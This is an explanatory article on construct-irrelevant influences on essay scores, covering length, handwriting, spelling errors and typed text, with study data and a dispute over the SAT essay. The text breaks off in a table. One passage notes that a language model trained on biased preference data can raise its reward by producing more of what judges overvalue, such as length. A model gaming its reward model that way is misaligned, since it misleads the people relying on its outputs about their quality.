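# How length, handwriting, vocabulary and errors sway essay scores beyond the rubric

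## How essays are scored and what a rubric licenses

Essay scoring turns a reader's judgment of a piece of writing into a number or a grade. Schools use it for coursework and final exams, and testing organizations use it for admission tests and certificates of English. Unlike a multiple-choice test, an essay has no answer key, so a rater has to read it and decide how good it is. The rater may be a teacher, a trainee teacher or a professional scorer, and usually works from written instructions about what to reward. Scores still vary with features that the instructions omit or that raters are told to ignore, such as the essay's length or the neatness of the handwriting. Whether this variation is a mistake depends on what the score should measure, and finding out how large it is takes a particular kind of experiment.

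### Rubrics and raters

A rubric is the set of written criteria and level descriptions that a rater applies. Raters can use one in two ways. In holistic scoring, the rater judges the essay as a whole and gives it a single score, while in analytic scoring, the rater scores several dimensions separately, such as organization or grammar. These definitions come from *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), written for Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English.

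In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) gave trainee teachers of English seven analytic scales for scoring argumentative essays by secondary-school students. The short rubric below condenses two of those scales.

| Level | Support of arguments | Spelling and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Varied examples, relevance fully explained | Mostly correct |
| 3 | Different examples, relevance mostly explained | Mostly correct, few distracting errors |
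| 2 | A few examples, relevance partly explained | Partly correct, some distracting errors |
| 1 | Repetitive examples, relevance mostly unclear | Partly correct, many distracting errors |

Raters give the main essay on New York's high-school English exam a single holistic score of up to 6. The rubric in the New York State Education Department's *Regents Exam in ELA Rating Guide* (2025) groups the criteria under four heads: content and analysis, use of evidence, organization and style, and control of conventions, which covers grammar, punctuation and spelling. Trainers tell raters to weigh all the qualities equally, so strength under one head can make up for weakness under another. One model essay earned a 6 even though it contains "prevelant" and "inpediment" and the official comment on its conventions matches the description of level 5.

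Phrases like "mostly explained" leave a lot of room for interpretation, which testing programs try to narrow by training raters on examples. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), scorers answer the question themselves, discuss the rubric alongside essays that already have agreed scores, and score a practice set. They then have two chances to score a qualifying set accurately, and those who fail both times may not score that question. Once live scoring begins, ETS supervisors may mix essays with expert consensus scores into a rater's work, or rescore some of the essays the rater has already scored.

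High-stakes programs often use double scoring, in which two raters score the same essay independently, and adjudication, in which a third settles large disagreements. New York still calls in a third teacher when the first two differ by more than one point (New York State Education Department, 2026). For a set of TOEFL essays by German and Swiss students, ETS averaged the two scores if they were one point apart and brought in a third rater if they differed by two or more (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020, *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*). Some programs now replace one of the two raters with software, as Massachusetts does for grade 10 essays.

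Double scoring protects a student from an eccentric rater, but not from a habit that raters share. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that an error every rater makes produces no difference between any two of them. For example, two raters who each add half a point for neat handwriting will still agree closely.

### The construct and what lies outside it

A construct is the ability or quality that a score is meant to measure, such as knowledge of history or skill in arguing a case. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) provides the standard terms for the ways a score can miss its construct. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. It may also be too broad, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of people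 who know the subject but read poorly. Messick counted only reliable variance, the kind that recurs, so a program cannot average it away by hiring more raters with the same habit.

Deciding what is irrelevant is harder than the definition suggests. Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious" and gave an example from mathematics. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may well be irrelevant to a score for mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had defined.

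Spelling works the same way. In the short rubric above, a rater who finds many misspellings should lower the right-hand score and has no reason to change the left-hand one. Massachusetts DESE's *2026 MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guide* (2026) also has raters give a grade 8 state test essay two scores, from 0 to 5 for idea development and from 0 to 3 for standard English conventions, and only the conventions scale refers to grammar and mechanics. A student who argued brilliantly and spelled badly could in principle get 5 for idea development and 1 for conventions. Under New York's single score, the same misspellings may legitimately lower the student's overall score, because spelling is among the criteria.

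Even where ideas and conventions have separate scales, what they measure can overlap. The idea development scale rewards "clear expression of ideas", and errors can become so dense that a reader can't follow the ideas. New York gives an illegible essay 0, so handwriting counts at the extreme although none of the four criteria mentions it. Length is even harder to assign to one scale. The Massachusetts conventions scale refers to it and the idea development scale does not, but idea development requires a "fully developed" central idea, and researchers disagree about whether length is a fair sign of development.

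A feature of a text is outside the rubric when the criterion being scored gives no reason to reward or penalize it. This depends on the criterion, so spelling can be outside the rubric for one column of a score sheet but not for the next.

Psychologists call it a halo effect when one property of a text influences the rating of a different, independent property. Jansen and colleagues produced one by preparing each of four essays in two versions, with either one or seven spelling and punctuation errors per 100 words. Their 51 trainee teachers gave the versions with few errors an average of 3.18 for spelling and punctuation and the others 1.78, as they should under the rubric. The average for support of arguments also fell, from 2.84 to 2.64, although the arguments were the same. This drop is small compared with the one for spelling and punctuation, but nothing in the wording of the support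 scale justifies it.

### Correlations and matched versions

A researcher without such an experiment would have trouble seeing the halo at all. Students who spell well often argue well too, so scores for spelling and scores for argument will rise together even if every rater keeps them strictly apart. A simple model of a score makes the difficulty exact:

*S* = *Q* + *wF* + *e*

Here *S* is the score a rater gives, *Q* is the quality the rater should be scoring, *F* is the amount of some feature outside the rubric, *w* is the weight raters give that feature, and *e* is random error. For an unbiased group of raters, *w* is zero.

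Suppose a researcher collects a thousand scored essays and finds that scores rise by half a point for every additional 100 words. Under the model, that slope is the sum of *w* and the amount *Q* rises with each 100 words. Raters may be adding half a point for length alone, they may be ignoring length while better writers happen to write more, or both may be partly true. Collecting more essays would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it would not separate the two parts.

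One partial remedy is to measure a proxy for *Q* and control for it. Fleckenstein and colleagues did this with the TOEFL essays, using the students' English grades, their reading and listening test scores, and their confidence as writers. They conceded that these measures did not capture all of language proficiency. Any quality that the proxy misses still contributes to the slope and looks like bias.

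A matched-version experiment is another way to estimate *w*. The researcher takes one text, makes versions that differ in a single feature, and has raters score them. *Q* is the same in both versions, so subtracting one average score from the other cancels it and leaves *w* times the difference in the feature, plus error that shrinks as more raters take part. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes a 1927 experiment by James in which teachers scored four average high-school compositions twice, with two months between the scorings to let them forget. Between scorings, James switched the good and the poor handwriting, and legibility alone made a difference of nine points.

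All of this depends on *Q* staying constant. Copying an essay out in worse handwriting doesn't change *Q*, because the words are the same. Adding misspellings doesn't change it either, as long as the score is for ideas. If the construct includes spelling, the misspellings change *Q* too, and the experiment measures a mixture of fair deduction and bias. Length is harder to isolate, because it is hard to add 200 words to an essay without adding or diluting content.

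For that reason, some researchers compare different essays that experts have scored as equally good. Fleckenstein and colleagues had 84 trainee teachers score short, medium and long essays to which two ETS raters had given identical scores. This holds the experts' score constant, but it holds *Q* constant only if the experts give no weight to length. If they favor longer essays, a long essay they scored 3 is slightly worse than a short one they scored 3, and the design estimates the trainees' weight on length minus the experts' weight. A result of zero could therefore mean that neither group is biased or that both are equally biased. Fleckenstein and colleagues call this question of the reference standard the most important limitation of their experiment.

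### How to read an effect size

Rating scales differ, and half a point means more on a scale of 1 to 4 than on a scale of 1 to 100. Researchers therefore report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In an invented example, one group of raters gives a neatly written essay 4.0 on average, a separate group gives the same essay in poor handwriting 3.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.0. Then *d* is (4.0 − 3.5) / 1.0, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score for the untidy copy would fall at about the 31st percentile of the scores for the neat one. The same half point would be a larger effect if the scores varied less. The TOEFL essays just described had a standard deviation of 0.72, which would make *d* about 0.7.

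Effect sizes are hard to compare when the same raters see every version, because researchers divide by different standard deviations. Some use the ordinary spread of scores. Others use the spread of the differences within each rater, which is often much smaller because a harsh rater is harsh on both copies, and the harshness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose that in the invented example every rater had scored both copies, and that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.8. The standard deviation of the differences would be about 0.63, and *d* would be 0.79, although the handwriting would still have lowered the score by half a point.

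The gap can be much wider in published work. Fleckenstein and colleagues report a *d* of 0.94 for the effect of length on their trainees, who on average preferred the short essays (3.11) to the long ones (2.70). The standard deviations were about 1.4, so the usual calculation, which divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, gives roughly 0.29. The larger figure matches a standard conversion from the study's significance test, which reflects how consistently raters responded to length. Both figures are calculated correctly, but a reader who compared the 0.94 with a *d* from separate groups of raters would conclude that length mattered about three times as much as it did.

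Reviews that pool many experiments have the same problem. Graham and colleagues combined nine estimates of the effect of poor handwriting, three of them from experiments in which the same raters scored both good and poor handwriting. Those three, between 1.10 and 1.30, are the largest of the nine. Their writers, in grades 6 and 8, were also younger than those in the other six, so the larger effects may be due to age rather than design. The pooled average does not separate the two explanations.

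### Preference data and reward models

Companies that build language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also depend on people's judgments of text. They show a person two answers to the same request and record which one the person judges better. A collection of these records is called preference data. Engineers use it to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. People who collect preference data have good reason to look to essay scoring, because their judges, much like essay raters, read a text, often with written guidelines, and give a verdict that will be used to train a program. McCaffrey and colleagues warn that software trained to predict human essay scores will reflect any biases in the raters. A reward model can pick up its judges' biases in the same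 way, and the language model can then get higher scores by producing more of whatever the judges overvalue.

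## Essay length

Researchers agree that longer essays tend to get higher scores, but they disagree about how much of the difference is deserved. Length is the easiest feature of an essay to measure. It is much harder to say whether raters should take it into account, because 100 extra words may add a reason, an example or nothing.

### How closely scores follow length

*Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed research for ETS on how essay length relates to scores. Most of the studies it covered found a correlation between 0.50 and 0.70, as Fleckenstein and colleagues report. Squaring these correlations shows that between a quarter and a half of the variation in scores goes along with length.

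The SAT, an American college admission test, is a typical case. In 2005 it added a 25-minute essay. Two raters each gave the essay a holistic score of up to 6, and the College Board, which runs the test, added the scores. In a study for the College Board, *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (2007), Kobrin, Deng and Shaw analyzed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. The average essay had 290 words and a total score of 7.1. Word count correlated 0.62 with the score and explained 39 percent of its variance. An essay 100 words longer than another scored about 1.3 points higher on average. The correlation was similar for all six essay topics (0.57 to 0.68) and for every gender, ethnic and language group (0.59 to 0.65).

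Some studies find a much closer link between length and score. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) examined 930 essays from an earlier, computer-based version of the TOEFL, each with a holistic score and six analytic scores. Length correlated about 0.90 with the holistic score, 0.88 with the score for development, and 0.60 to 0.67 with the score for mechanics, so a program that only counts words can predict human scores fairly well. Fourteen essays on one topic that had good ideas and language but weak mechanics averaged 371 words and a holistic score of 5.2, while another 18 that scored higher for mechanics than for anything else averaged 131 words and a holistic score of 2.8.

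These figures are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues told raters to give any essay under about 90 words the lowest score on all six analytic scales, since so short a text offered too little to judge. This rule ties even the mechanics score to length for the shortest essays. Mechanics may otherwise have little to do with length. In a study of first graders by Pohlmann-Rother, Schoreit and Kürzinger (2016), cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues, length correlated 0.62 with both overall quality and content, but only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling.

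Lee and colleagues also recalculated their correlations with length held constant. The correlation between development and the holistic score fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so raters' judgments of how well an essay developed its ideas added fairly little information about its overall score beyond what word count provided. Developing an idea may simply take more words, or raters may judge development partly by length.

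### The dispute over the SAT essay

Critics attacked the SAT essay for rewarding length when it was barely two months old. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, had received sample essays from the College Board at a conference. In a WUNC radio interview, *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay* (2005), he described realizing that he could score each one before reading it. According to Salon's *Testing, testing* (2005), he reviewed more than 50 samples, guessed ten scores out of ten from length alone, and concluded that anyone who did the same could be right over 90 percent of the time. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the shortest samples, at about 100 words, had the lowest score of 1, and the longest, at about 400, had the top score of 6.

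In the Los Angeles Times piece *New SAT*, Perelman also argued that the test encouraged wordiness and would reinforce students' habit of equating quantity with quality. One sample essay with a perfect score included the claim that ending secrecy might eliminate "internal division, but also possibly hate". The scoring guide also allowed factual errors that did not affect the quality of the essay, such as dating the American Revolution to 1842, so a student could fill space with invented details at little risk. A student who took the test that May told Salon that she and others had heard about the finding on the way there and "all tried to write as much as possible".

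The College Board replied that length and score were correlated and ought to be. Its vice president for public affairs, Chiara Coletti, told Salon that raters saw long essays with no point of view and short ones that accomplished "an amazing amount", but that both were rare. Kobrin and colleagues objected that Perelman had relied on a limited number of essays used for training raters. They also argued that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, one of the things SAT raters score. Their counterexamples were a 220-word essay that scored 11 out of 12 and a 329-word essay that scored 12.

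The larger sample supports the College Board on how strongly length and score are linked. Predictions from word count had a typical error of about 1.4 points on the 12-point total, compared with 1.7 for guessing the average every time. If the errors follow a bell curve, a prediction from length would come within half a point on the original 6-point scale a little over half the time, far below Perelman's 90 percent. His figure probably reflects how the samples were chosen. Test-makers pick training essays as clear examples of each score, and a clear example of a 1 is likely to be weak in every respect, including length.

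The College Board's own data raise some doubt about whether the link between length and score is fair. Some students believed that reaching the second page of the answer sheet raised their score by making the essay look long. Kobrin and colleagues found that essays reaching the second page averaged 7.4 and the others 5.3. Most of that gap reflects word count, but after they adjusted for it, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5, an effect size of 0.40. If two essays have the same number of words, one takes up more space only because of larger handwriting or wider spacing, and neither improves the argument. Graders therefore seem to have rewarded the appearance of length. The evidence is not conclusive, because the adjustment assumes that every additional word adds the same amount to the score. If the first 150 words matter more than later ones, very short essays will score lower than the adjustment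 predicts, and the analysis will wrongly attribute that difference to the second page. Word count explained 39 percent of the variance in scores, and reaching the second page added only about 1.5 percentage points.

Word count correlated less, at 0.42, with the score for the whole SAT writing section, which was three-quarters multiple choice and one-quarter essay. If length reflects writing ability, it should predict other evidence of that ability, and it does so only moderately. But multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether someone can develop an argument, the ability the College Board said length reflects.

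### A fair cue or a bias

Fleckenstein and colleagues call the two explanations of the correlation the appropriate heuristic assumption and the judgment bias assumption.

On the first view, a rater who responds to length is responding to something the score should measure. Rubrics for argumentative essays ask for reasons, examples and explanations, all of which take up space. Some researchers add that fluency, the ability to write a lot in the time available, is part of writing skill. Their case is stronger for people writing in a foreign language, who have to concentrate on finding words and forming sentences. A long text shows that the writer knows the language well enough to think about the content too.

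The second view is that raters reward length itself. If two essays make the same points with the same examples, one in 250 words and the other in 350, the longer one would score higher even if its extra words were only repetition or padding. Test-takers can add such padding deliberately. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) investigated the use of shell language, meaning ready-made phrasing that could frame almost any argument. For example, a student can lengthen an essay on any topic, without telling the reader anything about it, by opening with the statement that the issue is complex and deserves careful examination from several sides.

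Each position can be partly right, because length can be a good guide to quality across a thousand essays and still mislead a rater about one of them. Fleckenstein and colleagues took 1,308 TOEFL essays that two expert raters had agreed deserved a 2, 3 or 4, and divided them into thirds by length. Half of the longest third had a 4, compared with 5 percent of the shortest third. A hurried rater who took length as a sign of quality would often be right, but would be unfair to the 22 students who had earned a 4 with a short essay. The experts may have favored long essays themselves, in which case these figures exaggerate how good a guide length is. Similarly, when people choose the longer of two answers from a language model, the longer answer may be better, or they may be favoring length itself.

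### Students with equally good English

Fleckenstein and colleagues first tried to separate the two explanations statistically. They gave 2,722 eleventh-grade students in Germany and Switzerland 30 minutes to argue whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. The 2,389 valid essays averaged 311 words and ranged from 41 to 727. The researchers combined their proxies for quality, such as grades and reading scores, into a single measure of proficiency.

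More proficient students wrote longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. Proficiency, together with background variables such as gender and country, explained 38 percent of the variance in the experts' scores. Adding length raised this to 62 percent. Among equally proficient students, each additional 100 words was associated with a score about 0.36 points higher on the scale of 0 to 5. Without adjusting for proficiency, the difference was about 0.52 points, so proficiency accounts for less than a third of the link between length and score.

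Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that this could favor the bias explanation, but their measure covers only English, and the raters were also supposed to reward well-organized ideas and specific examples. If two students have the same grade and test results, but one can think of three good reasons and the other only one, the first will probably write more and should get a higher score. The analysis would attribute that difference in scores to length. The researchers recommend adding tests of grammar and vocabulary and a sample of the student's writing in their first language. The measure also leaves out effort, and a student who gave up after ten minutes would hand in a short, undeveloped essay however good their English was. The estimate of 0.36 therefore probably overstates the bias, but these data aren't enough to tell by how much.

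### Trainee teachers and the expert standard

In the second study by the same researchers, 84 trainee teachers each scored nine of 45 essays, one for each combination of three lengths and three expert scores, using the ETS raters' rubric. The average score fell by 0.33 points from short essays to medium ones and by another 0.08 from medium to long, although the researchers had expected the trainees to favor long essays. The total drop of 0.41 points, reported as a *d* of 0.94, was small compared with the effect of quality. The trainees gave essays with an expert score of 4 almost two points more than essays with an expert score of 2.

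The averages for each combination show where the drop occurred.

| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

Among the weakest essays, long ones scored 0.84 points below short ones. The difference was only 0.19 points at each of the other two levels.

Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude that inexperienced teachers undervalue length. They suggest that many language teachers see foreign-language writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more of them. Trainees, who were recently learners themselves, may be especially prone to this view. They may also have underestimated how hard it is to write a lot in 30 minutes, since comparable exams in German schools last closer to 90.

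The result doesn't require any dislike of length, however. Suppose that experts give an essay of quality *Q* and length *L* the score *E*, and that novices, here the trainees, give it the score *N*:

*E* = *Q* + *bL*

*N* = *Q* + *aL*

Here *b* and *a* are the weights that experts and novices give to length. Rearranging the first equation gives *Q* = *E* − *bL*, and putting this into the second gives:

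*N* = *E* + (*a* − *b*)*L*

When *E* is fixed, as it was in this experiment, the novices' scores change with length by *a* − *b*. A negative slope means that novices reward length less than experts do (*a* < *b*). Novices might punish length while experts ignore it, ignore it while experts reward it, or reward it somewhat less than experts do.

The trainees could have been rewarding length or penalizing it, depending on how biased the experts were. As a rough illustration, suppose the long essays had 150 more words than the short ones, and experts added 0.36 of a point per 100 words, which is what the first study would imply if its whole adjusted figure were bias. A long essay with an expert score of 3 would then really be 0.54 points worse than a short one with the same score, and unbiased novices would score it that much lower. The trainees' average gap was only 0.41, so on these assumptions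 they rewarded length slightly, by about 0.09 of a point per 100 words. If the experts had no bias, the same gap would mean the trainees took off about 0.27 of a point per 100 words.

Chance errors in the experts' scores are unlikely to have produced the negative slope. Longer essays are better on average, so a long essay with a 2 is more likely to have been scored too harshly than a short one with the same score. New raters should then score the long essay higher, which would raise the slope.

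Fleckenstein and colleagues favor the interpretation that the experts were at least partly right to reward length, because they find it implausible that inexperienced teachers would be less biased than highly trained raters. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it takes for granted much of what the experiment was meant to test, since raters can also pick up a shared habit in training.

Neither account easily explains why the drop was so much larger among weak essays. With constant weights, the equation predicts the same drop at every expert score. Mistakes and rambling may irritate readers more when a weak text is longer. The choice of essays could also be responsible. Long essays with a score of 2 are rare, and the researchers had only 15 to choose from. The five they used may have been unusual in ways unrelated to length. Each trainee also saw as many long weak essays as long good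 ones, which no teacher would see in a normal class.

### Experiments that varied length directly

A researcher can avoid the expert standard by giving teachers texts of different lengths and comparing the grades. In 2020 Fleckenstein and colleagues knew of only two studies of how length affects teachers' overall grades, and in both of them longer texts got higher grades. In one, by Birkel and Birkel (2002), 88 teachers graded texts by fourth graders without a scoring scheme. The texts were long, medium or short and had many or few spelling errors, and both length and spelling affected the grades. The other, by Osnes (1995), found effects of length and handwriting.

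The two designs measure different quantities, so the results for these teachers and the trainees don't necessarily contradict each other. A fourth grader's longer text usually has more in it, so part of the higher grade may be a fair reward for content. If quality rises by *q* with each unit of length, the slope in this kind of experiment is *a* + *q*, whereas in the experiment with matched expert scores it was *a* − *b*. The same raters could therefore produce a positive slope in one and a negative slope in the other.

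Kobrin and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2007. A researcher would write essays on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length, and have them scored in the usual way. The most telling result would be a padded version scoring higher than the original, because padding gives a rater no reason to raise a score, and some reason to lower it if the rubric rewards precise language or a clear focus.

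### Raters with more experience

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons of experienced and novice raters. In both, the experienced raters' scores correlated slightly more closely with essay length, which suggests that rewarding length is not just a beginner's shortcut that fades with experience.

One of these comparisons used 100 essays from a college-level test. Sixteen of the raters had scored thousands of essays over at least nine months. The other 14 came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and trained for about half an hour by scoring 20 essays, with immediate feedback on the correct score. The new raters' scores followed essay length less closely than the experienced raters' scores did.

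It is unclear whether the experts' closer attention to length made their scores more accurate. Their scores agreed better with the consensus scores, at a median correlation of 0.88 against 0.77 for the new raters, but the consensus was the average of the experts' own scores, so it would contain any habit they shared. A more independent check is a separate test of reading comprehension and verbal reasoning, and the two groups' scores matched its results equally well. If attention to length had helped the experts identify abler students, their scores should have matched the test results better. However, with so few raters, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, and a reading test does not measure everything that makes a good essay.

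As with the trainee teachers, the less experienced group in each of these comparisons gave length less weight. The training material is one plausible reason. Perelman found a near-perfect match between length and score in SAT samples that included the set used to train raters. Someone who learns the scale from such essays could easily learn that a 6 is long and a 2 is short, even if no trainer mentions it.

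Experience may also make raters more willing to go beyond the written criteria. In *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?*, Barkaoui (2010) asked 31 experienced and 29 novice raters to explain the holistic scores they gave to essays by learners of English. The experienced raters were more severe, paid more attention to linguistic accuracy and referred more often to criteria not in the rating scale. The novices gave more weight to argumentation. Raters influenced by length might not have mentioned it in their explanations.

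### Time limits and kinds of task

The link between length and score also depends on how long students have to write. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman later compared results from several tests, including some given at MIT. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. It accounted for 1.7 percent in Norton's 1990 study of untimed psychology essays, which had a limit of 1,250 words.

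Perelman argues that when students have to write quickly on a subject they have hardly thought about, raters have little to go on except length. The same figures could also be consistent with length being a fair cue. On this view, the number of words written in 25 minutes reflects how quickly a student can come up with ideas and put them into sentences, but over three days almost anyone can write as much as they want, so length no longer separates stronger writers from weaker ones.

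The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tests also differed in their students, topics and raters, and some set a target length. A target makes essays more similar in length, which weakens the correlation between length and score even if raters respond to each word exactly as before. In the SAT data, halving the spread of word counts and changing nothing else would reduce the share of score variance explained by length from 39 percent to about 14. This effect may account for part of the fall in Perelman's figures.

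In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, Powers and Fowles (1996) had about 300 prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The students scored significantly higher on average with the longer limit. Extra time can lead to longer essays, but it also allows for planning and revision, so the higher average alone cannot show which of these the raters rewarded.

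Whether speed should count depends on what the test is for. Perelman argues that nobody outside a testing room has to write on demand about a general topic they have never considered. A boss may want comments on a project within half an hour, but the employee already knows the project. Coletti defended the SAT essay by arguing that students need to write to a deadline in college exams and at work. If Coletti is right, some of the reward for length in a 25-minute essay is a legitimate reward for fluency. The argument is much weaker for an essay that students write at home over several days.

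The kind of text also matters. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that a five-paragraph argumentative essay needs a certain amount of detail, whereas readers usually expect an e-mail to be brief and may find a long one rambling. The ETS raters had extensive training in scoring five-paragraph essays, while language teachers see a much wider range of texts, including many e-mails. The researchers think this may be another reason the trainees and the experts treated length differently.

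## Handwriting, typed text and page appearance

James's 1927 experiment tested whether a neater copy would turn a C into a B. Legible handwriting raised scores by nine points, nearly a whole letter grade if the teachers used the usual 100-point scale. The teachers scored four compositions twice. According to Graham and colleagues, two went from good to poor handwriting between scorings and two from poor to good, so any general change in the teachers' strictness canceled out.

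James asked whether handwriting or quality was the "chief factor" in a teacher's grade. His experiment couldn't answer that because all four compositions were of average quality, but it did suggest that neater handwriting can raise the grade of an average composition.

### Nine experiments on handwriting

Graham and colleagues combined later experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. In October 2010 they searched research databases, screened nearly 7,000 entries and collected 55 documents. The 17 papers that qualified each reported an experiment on writing by students between first grade and college, and gave enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Almost all were matched-version experiments, and the raters were teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students or college instructors.

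Graham and colleagues averaged the effect sizes for each feature, giving more weight to the more precise ones and allowing the true effect to differ between experiments. Across nine handwriting estimates, the less legible version scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 1.05). The penalties for spelling errors (0.38) and grammar errors (0.56) were smaller. The handwriting penalty was 1.03 for school students and 0.39 for college students. A neatly written paper in the middle of the range would therefore fall to about the 15th percentile in school and the 35th in college if it were less legible.

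These figures come from large contrasts in legibility. In Sheppard's two 1929 experiments, the good version rated 90 on a 100-point handwriting quality scale and the poor one 30. An ordinary difference between two classmates probably matters less, but the experiments don't show how poor handwriting has to be before it lowers the score.

The estimates also vary widely, from a penalty of 1.30 to a tiny advantage of 0.07 for poor handwriting. Chance differences among raters would account for only about a fifth of this variation. Graham and colleagues attribute part of the rest to the writers' age, but the experiments with the three largest penalties also differ from the other six in their design and their instructions to raters.

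| | Three largest penalties | Other six estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty (*d*) | 1.10, 1.10 and 1.30 | Between −0.07 and 0.94 |
| Writers | Grades 6 and 8 | Grade 11 to college |
| Raters | Each scored good and poor handwriting | Separate groups |
| Instructions | Score overall writing quality, or not stated | Score the content |

The simple average is 1.17 for the three and 0.49 for the other six. Looser instructions could explain the gap, as could age and design. Only two of the six had high-school writers, and they found penalties of 0.94 and 0.38. The evidence that raters are harder on schoolchildren's handwriting than on college students' is therefore thin.

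The lower figure, about half a standard deviation, better shows how far raters depart from their instructions, because the raters in those six experiments had to judge content alone. Some raters who judge overall writing quality without a detailed rubric may reasonably think that presentation counts.

### Many raters, few texts

None of the nine experiments used more than four texts, and most used two. Graham and colleagues based the precision of each estimate on the number of raters, which is reasonable for predicting how other teachers would score the same texts but gives little information about other essays. Sheppard's two experiments had 225 teachers each, together more than half of the raters in all nine, and both used the same writing sample. If something about that sample made poor handwriting unusually irritating, it would have affected all 450 teachers, and adding more teachers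 wouldn't have revealed the problem.

In several experiments, one student with good handwriting and one with poor handwriting copied out the texts. A penalty for the poor handwriting might come from that student's cramped letters or childish style, and graders might penalize another student's untidy handwriting less.

The raters were also untrained, although in five of the nine experiments they were experienced teachers. The results therefore apply better to teachers grading exams at home than to professional scorers who have just practiced on agreed examples.

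*A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1976 experiment by Markham, which is not among the nine. Elementary-school teachers and student teachers scored papers that varied in both content and handwriting, and neater papers got higher scores whether the content was strong or weak. This is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to average papers.

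### Raters who overlook poor handwriting

Of the nine experiments, only Chase (1979) found no penalty for poor handwriting. Chase also told raters how well the supposed writer had done in the past. According to Wolfe and colleagues, raters with high expectations graded more generously, especially when the handwriting was poor. The overall effect could therefore be near zero because leniency toward supposedly good students offset a penalty for supposedly weak ones. Sheppard similarly suggested in 1929 that a teacher might give a messy paper the grade the student seemed to deserve without reading it.

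The rater's own handwriting may matter too. Huck and Bounds (1972), in *Essay Grades*, found that graders with neat handwriting gave lower grades to messy essays, while graders with messy handwriting made no such distinction. However, the study had only 34 graders, all trainee teachers. Grouped by their own handwriting and by the handwriting they read, they averaged eight or nine per group, so a few unusual graders could have produced the result. Graham and colleagues say it needs replication.

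Some teachers may consider neatness part of the work. In *The Effect of Variations in Handwriting and Print on Evaluation of Student Essays*, Klein and Taub (2005) gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had graded at 80 percent. The compositions varied in legibility, writing tool, and decorative touches such as color or underlining. The features that teachers considered relevant and fair had a cumulative effect on the grade, while teachers overlooked those they considered irrelevant. Legibility evidently affected grades, since Graham and colleagues calculated a penalty of 1.10 from this study after averaging the results for pen and pencil.

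That penalty is limited evidence of bias against poor handwriting. One student with good handwriting copied two sixth-grade papers, and another with poor handwriting copied two different ones. Three judges had found the four papers similar in quality, but any difference they missed would appear as an effect of handwriting. The teachers were also scoring overall quality, so they may have deliberately deducted points for careless presentation.

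### Typed essays can score lower

*Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?* (Powers, Fowles and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment in which essays got higher scores on average when handwritten than when typed. ETS researchers ran it when the company was preparing to offer Praxis, a set of tests for new teachers, on computer as well as on paper. They had expected typing to help, as it should if poor handwriting lowers scores. Thirty-two students had each written one essay by hand and another on a word processor. The researchers typed up the handwritten essays, copied out the typed ones by hand, and mixed the versions together for scoring. The handwritten versions scored higher whichever way the student had originally written the essay.

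ETS first published the results in a report by Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992). In a second experiment with new raters and changed training, the gap was about 25 percent smaller. The researchers considered the remaining effect small and expected it to have little if any influence on who qualified as a teacher.

In the meta-analysis, the typed version scored lower in all seven comparisons. The average penalty was 0.48, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.64, and chance could account for most of the variation between estimates. Raters in six of the seven comparisons had received some training, so a lack of training can't explain the result.

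These comparisons have the opposite weakness to the handwriting experiments, because each used dozens of essays but only between 4 and 28 raters. Graham and colleagues based the precision of the estimates on the number of essays. Four of the seven comparisons also come from one pair of researchers, who took their essays from a single school district near Boston. This overlap makes the close agreement between the seven estimates less impressive.

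In the larger of their two studies, reported in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (2004), Russell and Tao typed up 172 handwritten essays from grades 4, 8 and 10, keeping every error. Each essay appeared in three formats, and a different pair of raters scored each format. The raters used the Massachusetts state test's scales at the time, which gave up to 6 points for topic development and up to 4 for conventions, so the two raters' combined total could range from 4 to 20.

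| Grade | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
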